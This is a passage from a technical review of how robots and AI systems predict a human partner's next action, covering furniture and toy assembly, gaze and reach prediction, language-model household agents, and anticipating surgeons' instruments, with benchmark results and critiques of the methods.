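If the program's estimated probability that the person wants to guide the robot stays above 90% for half a second, the arm moves towards their hand. The program then switches to a second tree that checks whether this was right. If the probability that the hand has turned towards a connector or the tray stays above 80% for more than a second, the arm goes back to its own work. This happened, for example, when someone reached for the robot because they thought a push had failed, and then saw that it hadn't.

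Ten people used four versions of the system, six times each. Huang and colleagues added small random errors to the robot's pushes so that some would fail.

| Version | Average time | Energy the person spent on the robot | Failed connections left per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works alongside, no repairs | 103 s | none | 1.84 |
| Person guides every push | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 |
| Tracking, no check | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 |
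| Tracking with the check | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 |

Tracking with the check spared people most of the physical work but took about two and a half times as long as guiding the robot by hand, partly because the robot moves slowly near people. In trials where the program misread someone at least once, the check reduced the energy people used from 20.5 joules to 9.3. Such misreadings were common, occurring in 33 of the 57 trials with the full system.

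The system also mostly recognizes actions rather than predicting them, anticipating the person by only about a second while the hand is moving. It plans a push only after its estimated probability that the person is working at a connector has been at least 80% for two seconds, and it then pushes the connectors in the order the person aligned them. It uses the same settings for everyone and does not learn the order a particular person prefers.

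Detecting a switch from one job to another requires a different kind of evidence. In a demonstration by Ghose and colleagues, a researcher began making a berry smoothie with a robot, then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the yoghurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while a Bayesian method that relied only on observation didn't detect it until the last step. Wrist tracking would have shown a hand moving towards a glass, which doesn't identify the recipe.

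### What each method needs and where it fails

| Method | What it needs before work starts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage grouping | Many people's recordings of the same job | A person who fits no group |
| Practice task | One short demonstration, effort ratings and a list of features | A consideration missing from the list, or different preferences in the real job |
| Hierarchical intention tracking | A hand-built tree of goals and the position of each target | A goal outside the tree |

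Two-stage grouping and the practice task with corrections both reached 82% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The first figure is the share of deliveries predicted correctly in assembling a bookcase, where often no delivery is needed, and the second is the share of actions predicted correctly in assembling an aeroplane.

For a person who fits no group, the sensible fallback is a model of the task that ignores habits and predicts the most common next step. A program could recognise such a person because no earlier person would have begun in the same way. Nemlekar and colleagues' grouping program doesn't check for this, although they suggest that a later version could ask the person for more information when its prediction is uncertain.

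Habits that change over time are harder to learn. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) separates differences between people from changes in one person, such as fatigue, stress and growing experience. Grouping treats a person's habits as fixed, because each recording shows someone building the bookcase once. The practice-task method treats the effort of each action as fixed, because people rate it beforehand. Fitting a long bolt may feel easy in the morning and hard after six hours of work, so someone who always leaves hard work until late could change their order without changing their preference. The program would then adjust the weights instead of the outdated effort rating.

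Correcting the weights helps when the practice task is misleading. For simulated people whose preferences in the real job were the opposite of those in practice, corrections raised accuracy from 62% to 69%, about the same as starting from random weights.

None of the experiments measured how fatigue or long experience affects predictions. The aeroplane took nine or ten minutes to assemble, and participants practised and planned their order first, which probably made them more consistent than someone starting an unfamiliar job. The HA-ViD recordings of repeated assemblies would be good data for measuring how quickly people settle on a preferred order and how often they change it afterwards.

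## Predicting from cameras, gaze and hand movement

The robot in the bookcase demonstration relied on an experimenter to report each step. Without one, a robot has to work out the current step from its sensors before it can use a task model or a list of habits to predict the next one.

### Recognising the current step

In 2020, Ben-Shabat and colleagues tested several networks on the IKEA ASM dataset, and the best labelled about 60% of frames correctly with one camera. The same network scored 61% from the front, 58% from above and 52% from the side. Averaging the outputs for the three views raised the score to 63%, and adding the positions of the person's joints raised it to 64%. Joint positions alone gave 38%.

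One reason for that low score is that someone picking up a shelf moves much like someone picking up a table leg. Aganian, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *How Object Information Improves Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition in Assembly Tasks*, addressed this by treating the centre of each detected object as an extra joint of the body. This raised their best network's accuracy from 75.0% to 80.2%, and from 39.5% to 49.0% when every class counted equally. Accuracy reached 85.4% when the object labels supplied with the dataset replaced the detected objects, so a better object detector would help. Object information also helped when the action labels didn't name objects. With the labels merged into 12 verbs, such as "pick up" and "attach", the supplied object positions raised accuracy from 85.8% to 92.0%.

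These scores are not comparable with the 2020 ones, because the network received each action as a separate clip, already cut at its start and end. A robot watching someone work has to find those boundaries itself, which is much harder. In *Pose-Aware Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2025), one of the comparison methods labelled 53% of IKEA ASM frames correctly but scored only 23.6 out of 100 when a predicted step had to overlap the real one by at least half to be correct. The second kind of score matters more for a robot that has to count table legs.

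*Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2026) describes a network, trained on joint positions, that labelled 67% of IKEA ASM frames correctly. The same type of network had scored 37% in 2020. Part of the gain probably comes from the test, since Fant-Male and Pieters split the recordings at random and so tested the network in rooms that also appeared in its training data. Its F1 was only 0.27, which suggests that it did well on common actions and badly on rare ones. On HA4M, where everyone builds the same gear train, the same type of network reached 89% accuracy and an F1 of 0.88.

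*Odyssey* (2026) proposes IKEA ASM as a test for a new kind of model and still uses the 2020 results as its reference. The networks described here are all small and were trained mainly on the assembly recordings, so a large video model could well do better.

### How errors accumulate

If a camera system recognises each step with 95% accuracy, its errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, the chance that it labels the first 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It would need 99.5% accuracy on each step to raise that chance to 90%. Aganian and colleagues achieved 80% accuracy on clips. On the same assumptions, a system with that accuracy would have a 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, chance of producing an error-free record of a typical IKEA ASM assembly, which has about 15 actions.

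Missing a leg does more damage than mistaking tightening for spinning, because it makes the leg count wrong and throws off later predictions too.

A network's frame-by-frame errors come in runs, for example while the person's arm hides the part. A run of errors is harder to correct than the same number of scattered ones. An IKEA ASM action lasts about 150 frames. If a network labelled 60% of frames correctly and its errors were independent, the most common label over those 150 frames would be correct more than 99% of the time, and recognising whole steps would be easy.

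### Keeping track of the assembly

A program can use information about the task to correct some of the camera system's errors. If someone has just picked up a leg and the system labels their next action as flipping the table, the label is probably wrong. Fant-Male and Pieters compared five ways of making these corrections, all of which start from a fixed list of steps. For the IKEA coffee table, the list is "pick up leg, spin leg" four times, then "flip table", "pick up shelf" and "attach shelf", with an idle state at each end. The program has to estimate which step the person is on at each moment.

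- **Fixed rules.** The program moves to the next step after three readings in a row that match it. If the next step is the same action again, it moves on when the average duration of that action has passed.
- **Rules with a probabilistic timer.** The program also moves on when there is a 90% probability that the current action has finished, judging by how long it took in the training recordings.
- **A hidden Markov model.** This model treats the true step as hidden and the camera's label as an unreliable clue to it. At each reading, it gives a 70% probability to staying on the same step, 22.5% to moving on one step and 7.5% to skipping one.
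- **A network for the whole task.** A small recurrent neural network, a type that processes readings in order and keeps a memory of them, learns the sequence from recordings of that task.
- **A network for each action.** One general network estimates whether an action has started and finished, and the program chains copies of it together, one for each step.

They first gave each method the correct action labels, and then the labels from their camera system. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for identifying the current step. The IKEA ASM figures are averages over three pieces of furniture.

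| Method | HA4M, correct labels | HA4M, camera labels | IKEA ASM, correct labels | IKEA ASM, camera labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40.2 | 41.4 | 82.0 | 36.6 |
| Rules with timer | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.7 | 50.4 | 64.2 | 39.8 |
| Network for the whole task | 64.1 | 57.3 | 31.7 | 21.0 |
| Network for each action | 48.7 | 46.0 | 22.5 | 18.2 |

With a real camera system, the best scores were 57.3 on HA4M and 46.4 on IKEA ASM, so these methods only partly keep errors from accumulating. No method was best on both datasets.

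HA4M is hard even with correct labels because people fit three bearings in a row and then three planet gears in a row. The label stays the same throughout each run, so only the elapsed time shows whether someone is on the second gear or the third. The hidden Markov model doesn't account for how long each action takes. Its 70% chance of staying in the same step implies that every step lasts 1/0.3, or about 3.3 readings, on average. The timer does account for duration, but if an action takes 6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, it reaches its 90% threshold only after 8.6 seconds. The program therefore usually detects a repeated step a few seconds late.

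On IKEA ASM, the fixed rules worked well with correct labels because "pick up leg" and "spin leg" alternate, so each change of label marks a new step. The network for the whole task did badly, probably because it had only 63 to 66 training recordings per piece of furniture and because people varied the order of steps and corrected mistakes. HA4M provided 151 recordings of a more uniform task.

Fant-Male and Pieters also replaced 30% of the correct labels with random ones, and the F1 of the fixed rules on IKEA ASM fell only from 82.0 to 78.1. With labels from the camera system, which was wrong on 33% of frames, it fell to 36.6. The error rates are almost the same, so the difference must come from the kind of error. Random errors rarely produce three matching wrong labels in a row, whereas a camera system that misreads an action can repeat the same wrong label for seconds. Testing a tracker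 only with random errors will therefore overestimate its performance.

Fant-Male and Pieters left out the fourth piece of furniture, the Kallax drawer, because people's actions varied so much that they couldn't reliably establish the true state of the assembly at each moment. The IKEA ASM average therefore covers only the more regular furniture. A list with no branches is also a poor model of such a varied task. A program could instead track the probability of each state in a learned automaton, which allows several orders, but they didn't test one.

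Another approach is to look at the parts. In *Robustifying Long-term Human-Robot Collaboration through an Intent- and Progress-Aware Framework*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a colour and depth camera to detect the parts of a toy car and matched their positions to a 3D model of the finished car. The system identified the state of the assembly correctly 94% to 96% of the time, depending on the stage. Because it can work out the state afresh from each view, missing a part once doesn't have to cause later errors. The method needs a 3D model of every part and a clear view of the work, and the team tested it on only one toy.

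### Gaze and the start of a reach

Knowing the current step narrows down what the person might do next. A glance or the start of a reach can then help identify which action they have already chosen.

Grand and colleagues don't report how far the eyes led the hand in their Duplo recordings or how well gaze predicted the next block. They published raw gaze positions without identifying when the gaze settled on a block, so anyone measuring the lead has to do that first. An arm can also block a table-mounted eye tracker, and some participants have no gaze data because the tracker couldn't be calibrated to their eyes.

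In *Optimizing Multitask Industrial Processes with Predictive Action Guidance*, Mehta, Arvind and colleagues (2025) measured how well their network predicts the next action in Meccano, a set of 20 head-camera videos of people building a toy, with 61 possible actions. The network combines information about gaze, hands and nearby objects, and makes predictions at eight time horizons.

| Time before the action | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
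|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 27.8% | 63.8% |
| 1 s | 29.8% | 64.5% |
| 0.5 s | 30.5% | 65.8% |
| 0.25 s | 30.5% | 64.9% |

Accuracy barely rose as the action approached, though it should have climbed steeply if the eyes or hands had revealed the choice in the last second. One second before the action, the network's top-1 accuracy was 28.2% using the objects alone. Adding only gaze or only hands left this almost unchanged, and adding both raised it to 29.8%. Most of the predictive information therefore came from the objects in view, which suggests that the network was mainly learning what people tend to do in a given situation. It saw at most about three seconds of video before each prediction, so it couldn't count the parts already fitted. Mehta and colleagues also filtered the network's suggestions with a graph of which action follows which, but they don't report the accuracy of the graph alone,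 which would have been a useful baseline.

The reach itself is easier to recognize. Yu and colleagues' program tracks 15 points on the upper body, uses the last five frames to forecast the next five, and classifies the movement as reaching for connectors, screws or wheels, or as none of these. It was trained on movements from two people and was 96% accurate on movements from four, including some not in the training data. They give the forecast's length in frames rather than seconds, but at 30 frames per second it would be a sixth of a second. Adapting the forecast to each user during the work reduced its error by 19% but raised classification accuracy only from 96.17% to 96.26%.

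With a second person in view, these predictions were 51% accurate because the program sometimes tracked the wrong body. Smoothing the movement data raised accuracy to around 70%, and selecting the closest person before estimating the pose raised it to 96%. Selecting the closest person would be less reliable where several people work close to the robot.

Even when a robot recognises a reach correctly, it may not be able to tell what help the person needs. Someone who reaches for a connector probably needs a tube next, but at some stages of building the car, either a short or a long tube could be the right one. Yu and colleagues' system proposed a feasible next step at least 97% of the time. But when the robot relied on vision, the ten people working with it got the right help only 50.8% of the time, because a feasible step is often not the one the person has in mind. When people could also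 say "short" or "long", they got the right help 93.3% of the time. Speech alone gave 77.5%, so the cameras helped too, but less than speech did.

### Predicting movement and action together

A person's action determines how their hand will move, so the movement is evidence about the action. The model in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni, 2026) uses this relationship in both directions. It updates the probability of each action from the latest movement, much as the earlier methods update their beliefs. It then removes impossible combinations, such as one hand doing two things at once, and uses the most probable action to forecast the movement.

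They tested parts of the model on a simulated arm reaching for three target areas, each a 5 cm cube. Each reach consisted of 251 samples. The movement forecaster used 100 samples to predict the next 50, which took less than 0.2 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. A separate classifier predicted the target from a growing portion of each reach. The table shows how much of the reach the classifier needed before its accuracy peaked.

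| Start of the reach | Possible targets | Without noise | With noisy data included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting position | A, B or C | 68% | 92% |
| A | B or C | 12% | 52% |
| B | A or C | Nearly all | All, with lower accuracy |
| C | A or B | 88% | 96% |

The paths to the other targets apparently separate early when the hand starts from A, but stay similar almost to the end when it starts from B. So how early a robot can recognise a reach depends on the workspace layout. Arranging the parts so that reaches from the hands' usual resting place go in clearly different directions might help more than improving the classifier.

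Noise lowered accuracy in most cases. In a version that received only ten samples at a time, adding noise reduced accuracy from 95% to 66% for reaches from the resting position, and from 89% to 50%, which is chance for two targets, for reaches from B. In a demonstration of 15 reaches in a row, the classifier identified 14 targets correctly. All of these movements came from a program that calculates an efficient path, and people hesitate and change direction more than the program does.

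A reach is also short. If it takes one second and the robot recognises the target 68% of the way through, about a third of a second remains. That might be enough for the robot to move its arm aside, but not to fetch a part. To fetch one in time, the robot has to start before the reach, using a prediction based on the task and the person's habits. It can then use the reach to confirm the prediction or cancel the fetch.

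Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose that, after someone spins in a leg, the task model gives a probability of 0.6 to tightening it and 0.4 to picking up the next one. The hand then starts moving in a way that is four times as likely if the person is going for the next leg. The probability of "pick up leg" becomes

0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.73.

The robot could have moved towards the legs when the probability was 0.4 and picked one up when it reached 0.73. These numbers are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the program has accurate estimates of how likely each movement is under each action.

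### Language and vision-language models

The methods described so far learn from recordings of the task or need a person to describe it. A language model has general knowledge of how parts fit together from the text it was trained on, and a vision-language model can also take in pictures. Either can predict the next steps from a description of the work so far and a few examples, which is useful when nobody has recorded the task.

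Gramopadhye, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, used a vision-language model to take over a half-finished job. They had 495 recordings of 19 people building one of eight structures from five identical wooden blocks. The people did this in simulation by remotely controlling two robot arms. The program receives the actions so far and a picture of the table, and works as follows:

1. It asks the model which of the eight structures the person is building.
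2. It asks for the location and orientation of each block, and stores the answers in a fixed format with four entries per block.
3. It asks for the remaining actions.
4. For each action, it asks how the table would look afterwards.
5. It counts how many of the 20 entries differ from the finished structure, and cuts the plan off where the difference is smallest.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 from that point, up to three times in the main tests.

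The baseline used the same model and inputs to guess the structure and list the remaining actions, but didn't track the state of the table. Each cell below gives the baseline's figure first and STEP's second. "Executable actions" is the share of planned actions that could be carried out, and "overlap" measures how closely the plan matched what the person did next.

| Share of the job already done | Executable actions | Entries wrong at the end (of 20) | Overlap with the person's actions |
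|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% / 85% | 5.96 / 5.08 | 50% / 45% |
| 50% | 66% / 85% | 4.79 / 4.05 | 44% / 39% |
| 70% | 73% / 85% | 3.23 / 2.64 | 38% / 34% |
| 90% | 81% / 82% | 1.41 / 0.91 | 20% / 16% |

Gramopadhye and colleagues report relative improvements of 32.8% in executability and 14.8% in final error when 30% of the job was done, but the gain in executability had almost disappeared by 90%. Part of the gap with the baseline comes from the scoring. The baseline doesn't specify exactly where a block should go, so they picked one of the possible results at random.

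The measure in the last column is the closest to predicting a partner's next action, and STEP did worse than the baseline on it at every stage. Gramopadhye and colleagues attribute this to STEP's plans being about three actions shorter and to mistakes in the recordings. They point out that several sequences can lead to the same structure, so a good plan need not match the person's. That is a fair defence of STEP as a planner, but a predictor has to match what the person does.

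STEP also relied on human labels for the actions so far, so its scores don't include recognition errors. Even so, it identified a possible structure only 67% to 75% of the time, and wrong entries in its description of the current table rose from 2.5 to 4.9 out of 20 as the structure grew. A run took 148 seconds on average, longer than the average IKEA ASM assembly, while the baseline took 18. This delay may be acceptable when someone hands over the rest of a job, but it is too long for helping with the next step.

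The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On a sample of 45 recordings, GPT-5.1 with STEP had a final error of 3.71, compared with 4.80 for the baseline. With the small GPT-4o mini, STEP did slightly worse than the baseline because the model identified the structure only 27% of the time. Stronger models should improve the speed and the guess about the structure, but the results don't show whether they would predict a particular person's choices better.

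*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested next-action prediction more directly. Two agents, one playing a robot and the other a human, did 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen, in simulated homes. A language model controlled each agent, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. The researchers varied whether an agent could see what its partner was doing when both were in the same room, whether the two shared what they knew about where objects were, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. They ran every combination with four models.

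The table shows how well the robot predicted the simulated human's actions, first with neither kind of shared information and then with both. Action types include "pick up" and "clean", and the last column counts only predictions that got the type right.

| Model | Right action type | Right main object, if the type was right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 38% | 54% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% → 56% | 63% → 67% |
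| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38% → 52% | 52% → 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28% → 49% | 52% → 62% |

On average, sharing information raised accuracy on the action type by about 15 points for both agents, but accuracy on the object by only 4 points for the robot and 1 for the human. At best, the robot got both the type and the object right 37% of the time. This is a problem for a helper that fetches things, because it must identify which object the person wants. Yu and colleagues' robot, for example, had to choose between a short tube and a long one.

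Even the scores for action type overstate how well the agents predict. Szlatincsán and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it named either the partner's current action or the next one, because the agents act at different times. An agent that sees its partner walking can therefore answer "navigate" without anticipating anything. When only the next action counted, accuracy on the type fell by more than a third on average, and the best score was 35%. With complete knowledge of where everything was, the larger Llama model reached only 46%.

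Making the agents predict also lowered the share of tasks completed in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the one exception was within the range of chance. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent that expects its partner to do something treats it as done, so if the prediction is wrong, nobody does it. This fits their finding that the agents duplicated less work in most of these comparisons. The instruction to predict also came with a longer prompt that described the partner's possible actions, so prediction itself may not account for the whole loss.

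By contrast, letting agents see each other's current actions reduced unnecessary work with all four models, by as much as 11 points for Gemini. The agents coordinated better by reacting to what their partner was doing than by guessing what it would do next. With DeepSeek, the harm from predicting fell from 7.1 points to 2.4 as the shared information made its predictions more accurate. Better predictions might eventually give a net benefit, but they never did in these tests. None of the four models is among the strongest now available. A language model also played the human, and a real person could be easier or harder to predict.

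## Anticipating the surgeon's next instrument

A scrub nurse chooses from fewer objects than the household agents did, and the operation follows a known course. But the nurse also has to offer each instrument soon enough that the surgeon isn't kept waiting, and not so soon that it gets in the way.

Most research on anticipating the surgeon's next instrument is about gallbladder removal. In the usual operation, laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the surgeon works through narrow tubes in the abdominal wall, called trocars, and watches the instruments on a screen. The surgeon closes the gallbladder's duct and artery with clips, cuts them with scissors, separates the gallbladder from the liver and takes it out in a bag. The operation already requires a camera inside the abdomen, so recordings are easy to collect. Most of these researchers use Cholec80, a collection of 80 recorded operations by 13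 surgeons in Strasbourg, each lasting 15 to 90 minutes.

Some programs estimate how long it will be until the surgeon next uses each instrument. Others predict the next instrument, but only when a change is near.

### Estimating the time until the next use

Rivoir, Bodenstedt and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Anticipation Tasks*, took the first approach. For every second of video, their network estimates the time t until each instrument next appears, up to a horizon of h minutes. The correct answer is

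min(t, h).

With a three-minute horizon, the network should output 1.5 for scissors that will appear in 90 seconds, and 3 for scissors that will appear in 20 minutes or never. It doesn't have to predict the distant future, and a steady 3 means that nobody needs to prepare the scissors.

Rivoir and colleagues trained the network on 60 Cholec80 operations and tested it on the other 20. It predicts five instruments that surgeons use only briefly: the clipper, the scissors, the specimen bag, the irrigator (which rinses the area) and bipolar forceps (which stop bleeding with an electric current). The scissors appear in only 1.8% of frames. Since most frames are far from any use of a given instrument, they averaged the error separately for frames where the instrument is about to be used within the horizon and frames where it isn't, then averaged the two results.

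With a three-minute horizon, the network's error was 0.64 minutes, or 38 seconds. A program that always answered "three minutes or more" would be right whenever the instrument was at least that far off, and wrong by at least 1.5 minutes on average otherwise. Weighting the two cases equally gives an error of at least 0.75 minutes, so the network does only somewhat better. Rivoir and colleagues instead compared it with two baselines built from the typical timing of each instrument. The first had an error of 0.85 minutes. The second, which also knew in advance how long the operation would last, had an error of 0.71 minutes and beat the network only on the specimen bag, which surgeons always use near the end.

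Rivoir and colleagues also estimate how uncertain the network's predictions are. They run the network on each video ten times, each time with a different random 20% of its units switched off. They then compare the runs on a second output, which gives the probability that an instrument is coming up, in use or neither. The variation between runs shows how much the answer depends on the details of the network.

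Suppose, with invented numbers, that two runs both give a probability of 0.5 that the scissors are next in one frame, while in another frame one run gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both frames. The variance between runs, called *epistemic* uncertainty, is 0 in the first frame and 0.16 in the second. The average of p(1 − p) within the runs, called *aleatoric* uncertainty, is 0.25 in the first and 0.09 in the second. More training recordings might settle the second case, but they wouldn't settle the first, because the image itself is ambiguous.

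A surgeon who has just clipped the duct will soon cut it, so uncertainty about the scissors should fall when the clipper appears. It fell clearly for the probabilities but only marginally for the time estimates. Uncertainty tracked error best for the scissors, the clipper and the specimen bag, and less well for the irrigator and the bipolar forceps. Discarding the most uncertain predictions lowered the error, but Rivoir and colleagues measured this with a score they advise against using, because a program can improve it by adding small errors when the instrument is far from being used. They tested only whether uncertainty rises with error, which is a weaker property than calibration.

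### The Munich robotic scrub nurse

In *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments*, Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues (2024) took the second approach for a robot arm at a hospital of the Technical University of Munich. The arm stands beside the operating table and passes instruments to the surgeon. It moves more slowly than a human nurse, so it has to start before the surgeon asks.

The video shows when instruments enter and leave the abdomen, but not when the surgeon asks for one. Wagner and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the moment the old instrument disappears from view. They wanted a prediction three seconds before that moment, allowed three seconds of tolerance on either side, and then extended the period by one second so that the network could also learn from the disappearance itself. They divided each recording into three kinds of period:

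- **The prediction window** runs from six seconds before the old instrument disappears to one second after. The network should name the next instrument here.
- **The resting window** comes just before it. The network should predict nothing, because a false start would send the slow arm the wrong way and delay the right movement.
- **The disregard window** fills the time between a prediction window and the next resting window. The network should predict nothing here either, but a prediction doesn't count against it.

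During an operation, the network doesn't know where these windows begin. It has to work out from the picture that a change is near.

The first of the program's three stages examines single frames using three networks. The first network, trained to recognise 12 instruments, 11 phases of the operation and 11 actions, turns each frame into 2,048 image features and 34 probabilities. The second network finds each instrument and measures its position and size. The third network outlines the organs and the tips and shafts of the instruments.

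The second stage is a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant moments in a sequence. It uses only past frames, as it must in a live operation, and predicts the current phase and, separately for each hand's trocar, the next instrument. Instrument changes are rare, so training gives them extra weight. Training also penalizes errors more heavily at the start of the prediction window than at the end, which pushes the network toward early predictions.

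The third stage corrects the result with a table of which instruments surgeons use in which phase. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the transformer gives the retrieval bag a probability of 0.55 and the scissors 0.45, but it gives the clipping and cutting phase 0.8 and the gallbladder packing phase 0.2. If the scissors belong only to the first phase and the bag only to the second, the products are 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for the scissors and 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for the bag. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.77 and 0.23, so the robot would fetch the scissors.

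### How well the Munich system predicts

Wagner and colleagues recorded 50 operations for the anticipation model and used 34 for training, 8 for choosing settings and 8 for testing. They used another 12 to train the two networks that locate and outline instruments. All 62 came from one hospital. The test operations averaged 30 minutes and 24 instrument changes, 20 in the right trocar and 4 in the left.

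They scored each instrument change by checking whether the network's first prediction in the resting and prediction windows was the right instrument. They report that the system anticipates 71.54% of instruments, but that figure is an F1 score. Recall, which is closer to the share of instrument changes predicted correctly, was 70.31%, or about 17 of the 24 changes in an operation. Precision was 77.15%, so nearly a quarter of the predictions were wrong.

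| Instrument | Trocar | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigator | Left | 95.7 |
| Grasper | Left | 95.7 |
| Coagulation suction tube | Right | 77.8 |
| Drain | Right | 77.1 |
| Clipper | Right | 75.7 |
| Biopsy forceps | Right | 68.5 |
| Retrieval bag | Right | 54.1 |
| Scissors | Right | 34.5 |
| Irrigator | Right | 16.6 |

Changes on the left are easy to predict because they mostly happen when one phase gives way to the next. They make up only a sixth of all changes, so if the score for them is about 96, an overall score of 71.54 implies about 67 for changes on the right.

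The scissors had the smallest timing error of the five instruments in Rivoir and colleagues' test. It is fairly easy to predict that scissors will follow the clipper within a minute or two, but harder to predict whether they will come at the very next change, because the surgeon may want more clips first. Surgeons usually put two clips on the patient's side of the duct and one on the other side, and do the same for the artery, but they add more if the anatomy is unusual. Most of the errors with the clipper and the scissors were misses, and the network often confused the order of the two. The network tended to predict nothing for the retrieval bag, since surgeons differ in when they pack the gallbladder.

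The score barely reflects how early the predictions came. A correct prediction one second after the old instrument has gone, when the surgeon is already waiting, counts as much as one made six seconds before. The test is also small, with about 193 instrument changes in eight operations. Wagner and colleagues give a margin of about one point, but this reflects only the variation between ten training runs, and testing on eight different patients could change the score by much more. They compared their transformer with another type of network, which scored 70.29%, but not with a simple rule such as choosing the instrument that most often followed the last one.

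Replacing the features from the first network with zeros lowered the F1 score by 33 points. Doing the same for the instrument positions lowered it by 7 points, and for the instrument outlines by 0.4. Another hospital could probably skip the outlines, since they made little difference and were the most laborious labels to produce, requiring experts to mark every instrument pixel by pixel.

### Later models

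Later work on Cholec80 has mostly kept the time estimates of Rivoir and colleagues. In *Adaptive Graph Learning from Spatial Information for Surgical Workflow Anticipation*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2024) locate the instruments and the tissue under treatment, and build a graph linking those that may be interacting. For each frame, the program chooses three graphs from the ten most common combinations. One model covers all horizons, whereas earlier researchers trained a separate model for each.

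Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoStoDet-DDPM*, were concerned that networks learn the typical operation and predict it for everyone. They train a diffusion model alongside their main network. The diffusion model learns to recover the correct times from random noise using the main network's features, which pushes those features to represent the different ways an operation might go. They remove the diffusion model after training, and the remaining network processes 91 frames a second.

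The table gives instrument prediction errors in minutes. The first figure in each cell is the balanced error described above. The second is the average error in the last tenth of the horizon before the instrument appears, which is the last 12, 18 or 30 seconds. The first row follows from the definitions. The other figures come from Yang and colleagues' comparison, and those for Rivoir and colleagues differ slightly from the originals. IIA-Net is an earlier network that uses instrument positions.

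| Model | 2-minute horizon | 3-minute horizon | 5-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not soon" (at least) | 0.50 / 1.90 | 0.75 / 2.85 | 1.25 / 4.75 |
| Rivoir and colleagues | 0.43 / 1.12 | 0.66 / 1.65 | 1.09 / 2.68 |
| IIA-Net | 0.38 / 1.01 | 0.58 / 1.46 | 0.92 / 2.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.39 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 1.21 | 1.03 / 1.49 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.39 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 1.28 | 0.91 / 1.77 |

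Over these five years, the balanced error at three minutes fell by a modest 15%, from 0.66 to 0.56. The errors just before use are more worrying for anyone who wants to build a robot nurse. With a two-minute horizon, Yang and colleagues' model was wrong by an average of 56 seconds in the last 12 seconds before the surgeon used the instrument. The model could produce that average by timing half of the uses well and missing the other half completely.

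Zhang and colleagues' model was more accurate in those last seconds at the longer horizons, but it raised more false alarms. On frames with no use within five minutes, its error was 0.73 minutes, compared with 0.29 for Yang and colleagues' model. It was also trained on extra labels, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The start of a new phase was easier to predict than the use of an instrument. In the last 12 seconds before a phase began, the error of Yang and colleagues' model was 0.52 minutes. The greater accuracy on phases fits the Munich system's success with instruments that surgeons change between phases.

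Newer tests come closer to what a nurse needs. *SurgStream* (2026) is a benchmark built from Cholec80 and a related collection of gallbladder operations. One of its tasks requires a program to give a reminder to prepare for the next phase. Each reminder has an earliest acceptable time and a deadline, so a correct reminder that comes too late fails.

*SurgAnt-ViVQA* (2025) tests vision-language models on questions such as which instruments the next step requires and how long the current step will last. In its published example, the surgeon would need a ring curette, a scraping instrument, in about 6.4 minutes. One competing model predicted a surgical drill in 36.6 minutes, while the paper's new model predicted the curette and came within three minutes of the right time. This is a single example, and an error of up to three minutes in six is still large for a nurse deciding when to pick up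 an instrument.

*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes results in anticipating surgical events as still limited to recordings from curated collections.

### Instruments that some operations never need

Yang and colleagues compare two gallbladder operations. In the first, the surgeon used the irrigator to wash away blood and bile, and their model anticipated this. In the second, the surgeon never needed it, but both their model and the best earlier one predicted that it would soon be used. The need for the irrigator depends on the patient and the surgeon. Yang and colleagues explain that most patients need it, and that the recordings include too few who don't for a network to learn the difference.

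The Munich results show the same problem within a single operation. In the left trocar, the irrigator belongs to a particular phase, and the system predicted it almost perfectly. In the right trocar, surgeons used it for bleeding or smoke, which happened three times in eight operations, and the F1 score was 16.6. A system that relied only on how often surgeons use the irrigator would treat these two cases alike.

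A program cannot predict a bleed that has given no sign, even with more recordings, though these would help it learn how often surgeons need the irrigator and perhaps which patients are likely to bleed. It is more practical to recognise the bleeding as soon as it appears and fetch the irrigator then, which is partly why Rivoir and colleagues chose to work from images. The helper could still act before the surgeon asks. A tear in the lens capsule during a cataract operation presents a similar problem.

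### What exists for cataract surgery

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues learned policies from CATARACTS that predict the next tool event from labels rather than video. Work using video has mostly predicted steps or the end of the operation. In *Surgical Video Understanding with Label Interpolation*, Kim, Jeong and Park (2025) report that Trans-SVNet, a network that combines each video frame with earlier ones, estimated the time until the next step on CATARACTS with a one-minute horizon and was competitive with methods such as IIA-Net.

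Zhang and colleagues tested their model on Cataract-101, in which operations last from 2 to 20 minutes. They labeled the instruments in 2,990 frames and the pupil in 2,157, and used these labels to predict how much of the operation remained. The average error was 0.99 minutes over the whole operation and 0.32 minutes in the last two minutes. It was 1.17 minutes for the eight of 20 test patients who had marked inflammation or scarring, and 0.88 for the others. These predictions could help a hospital call in the next patient, but a nurse couldn't tell from them which instrument to pick up.

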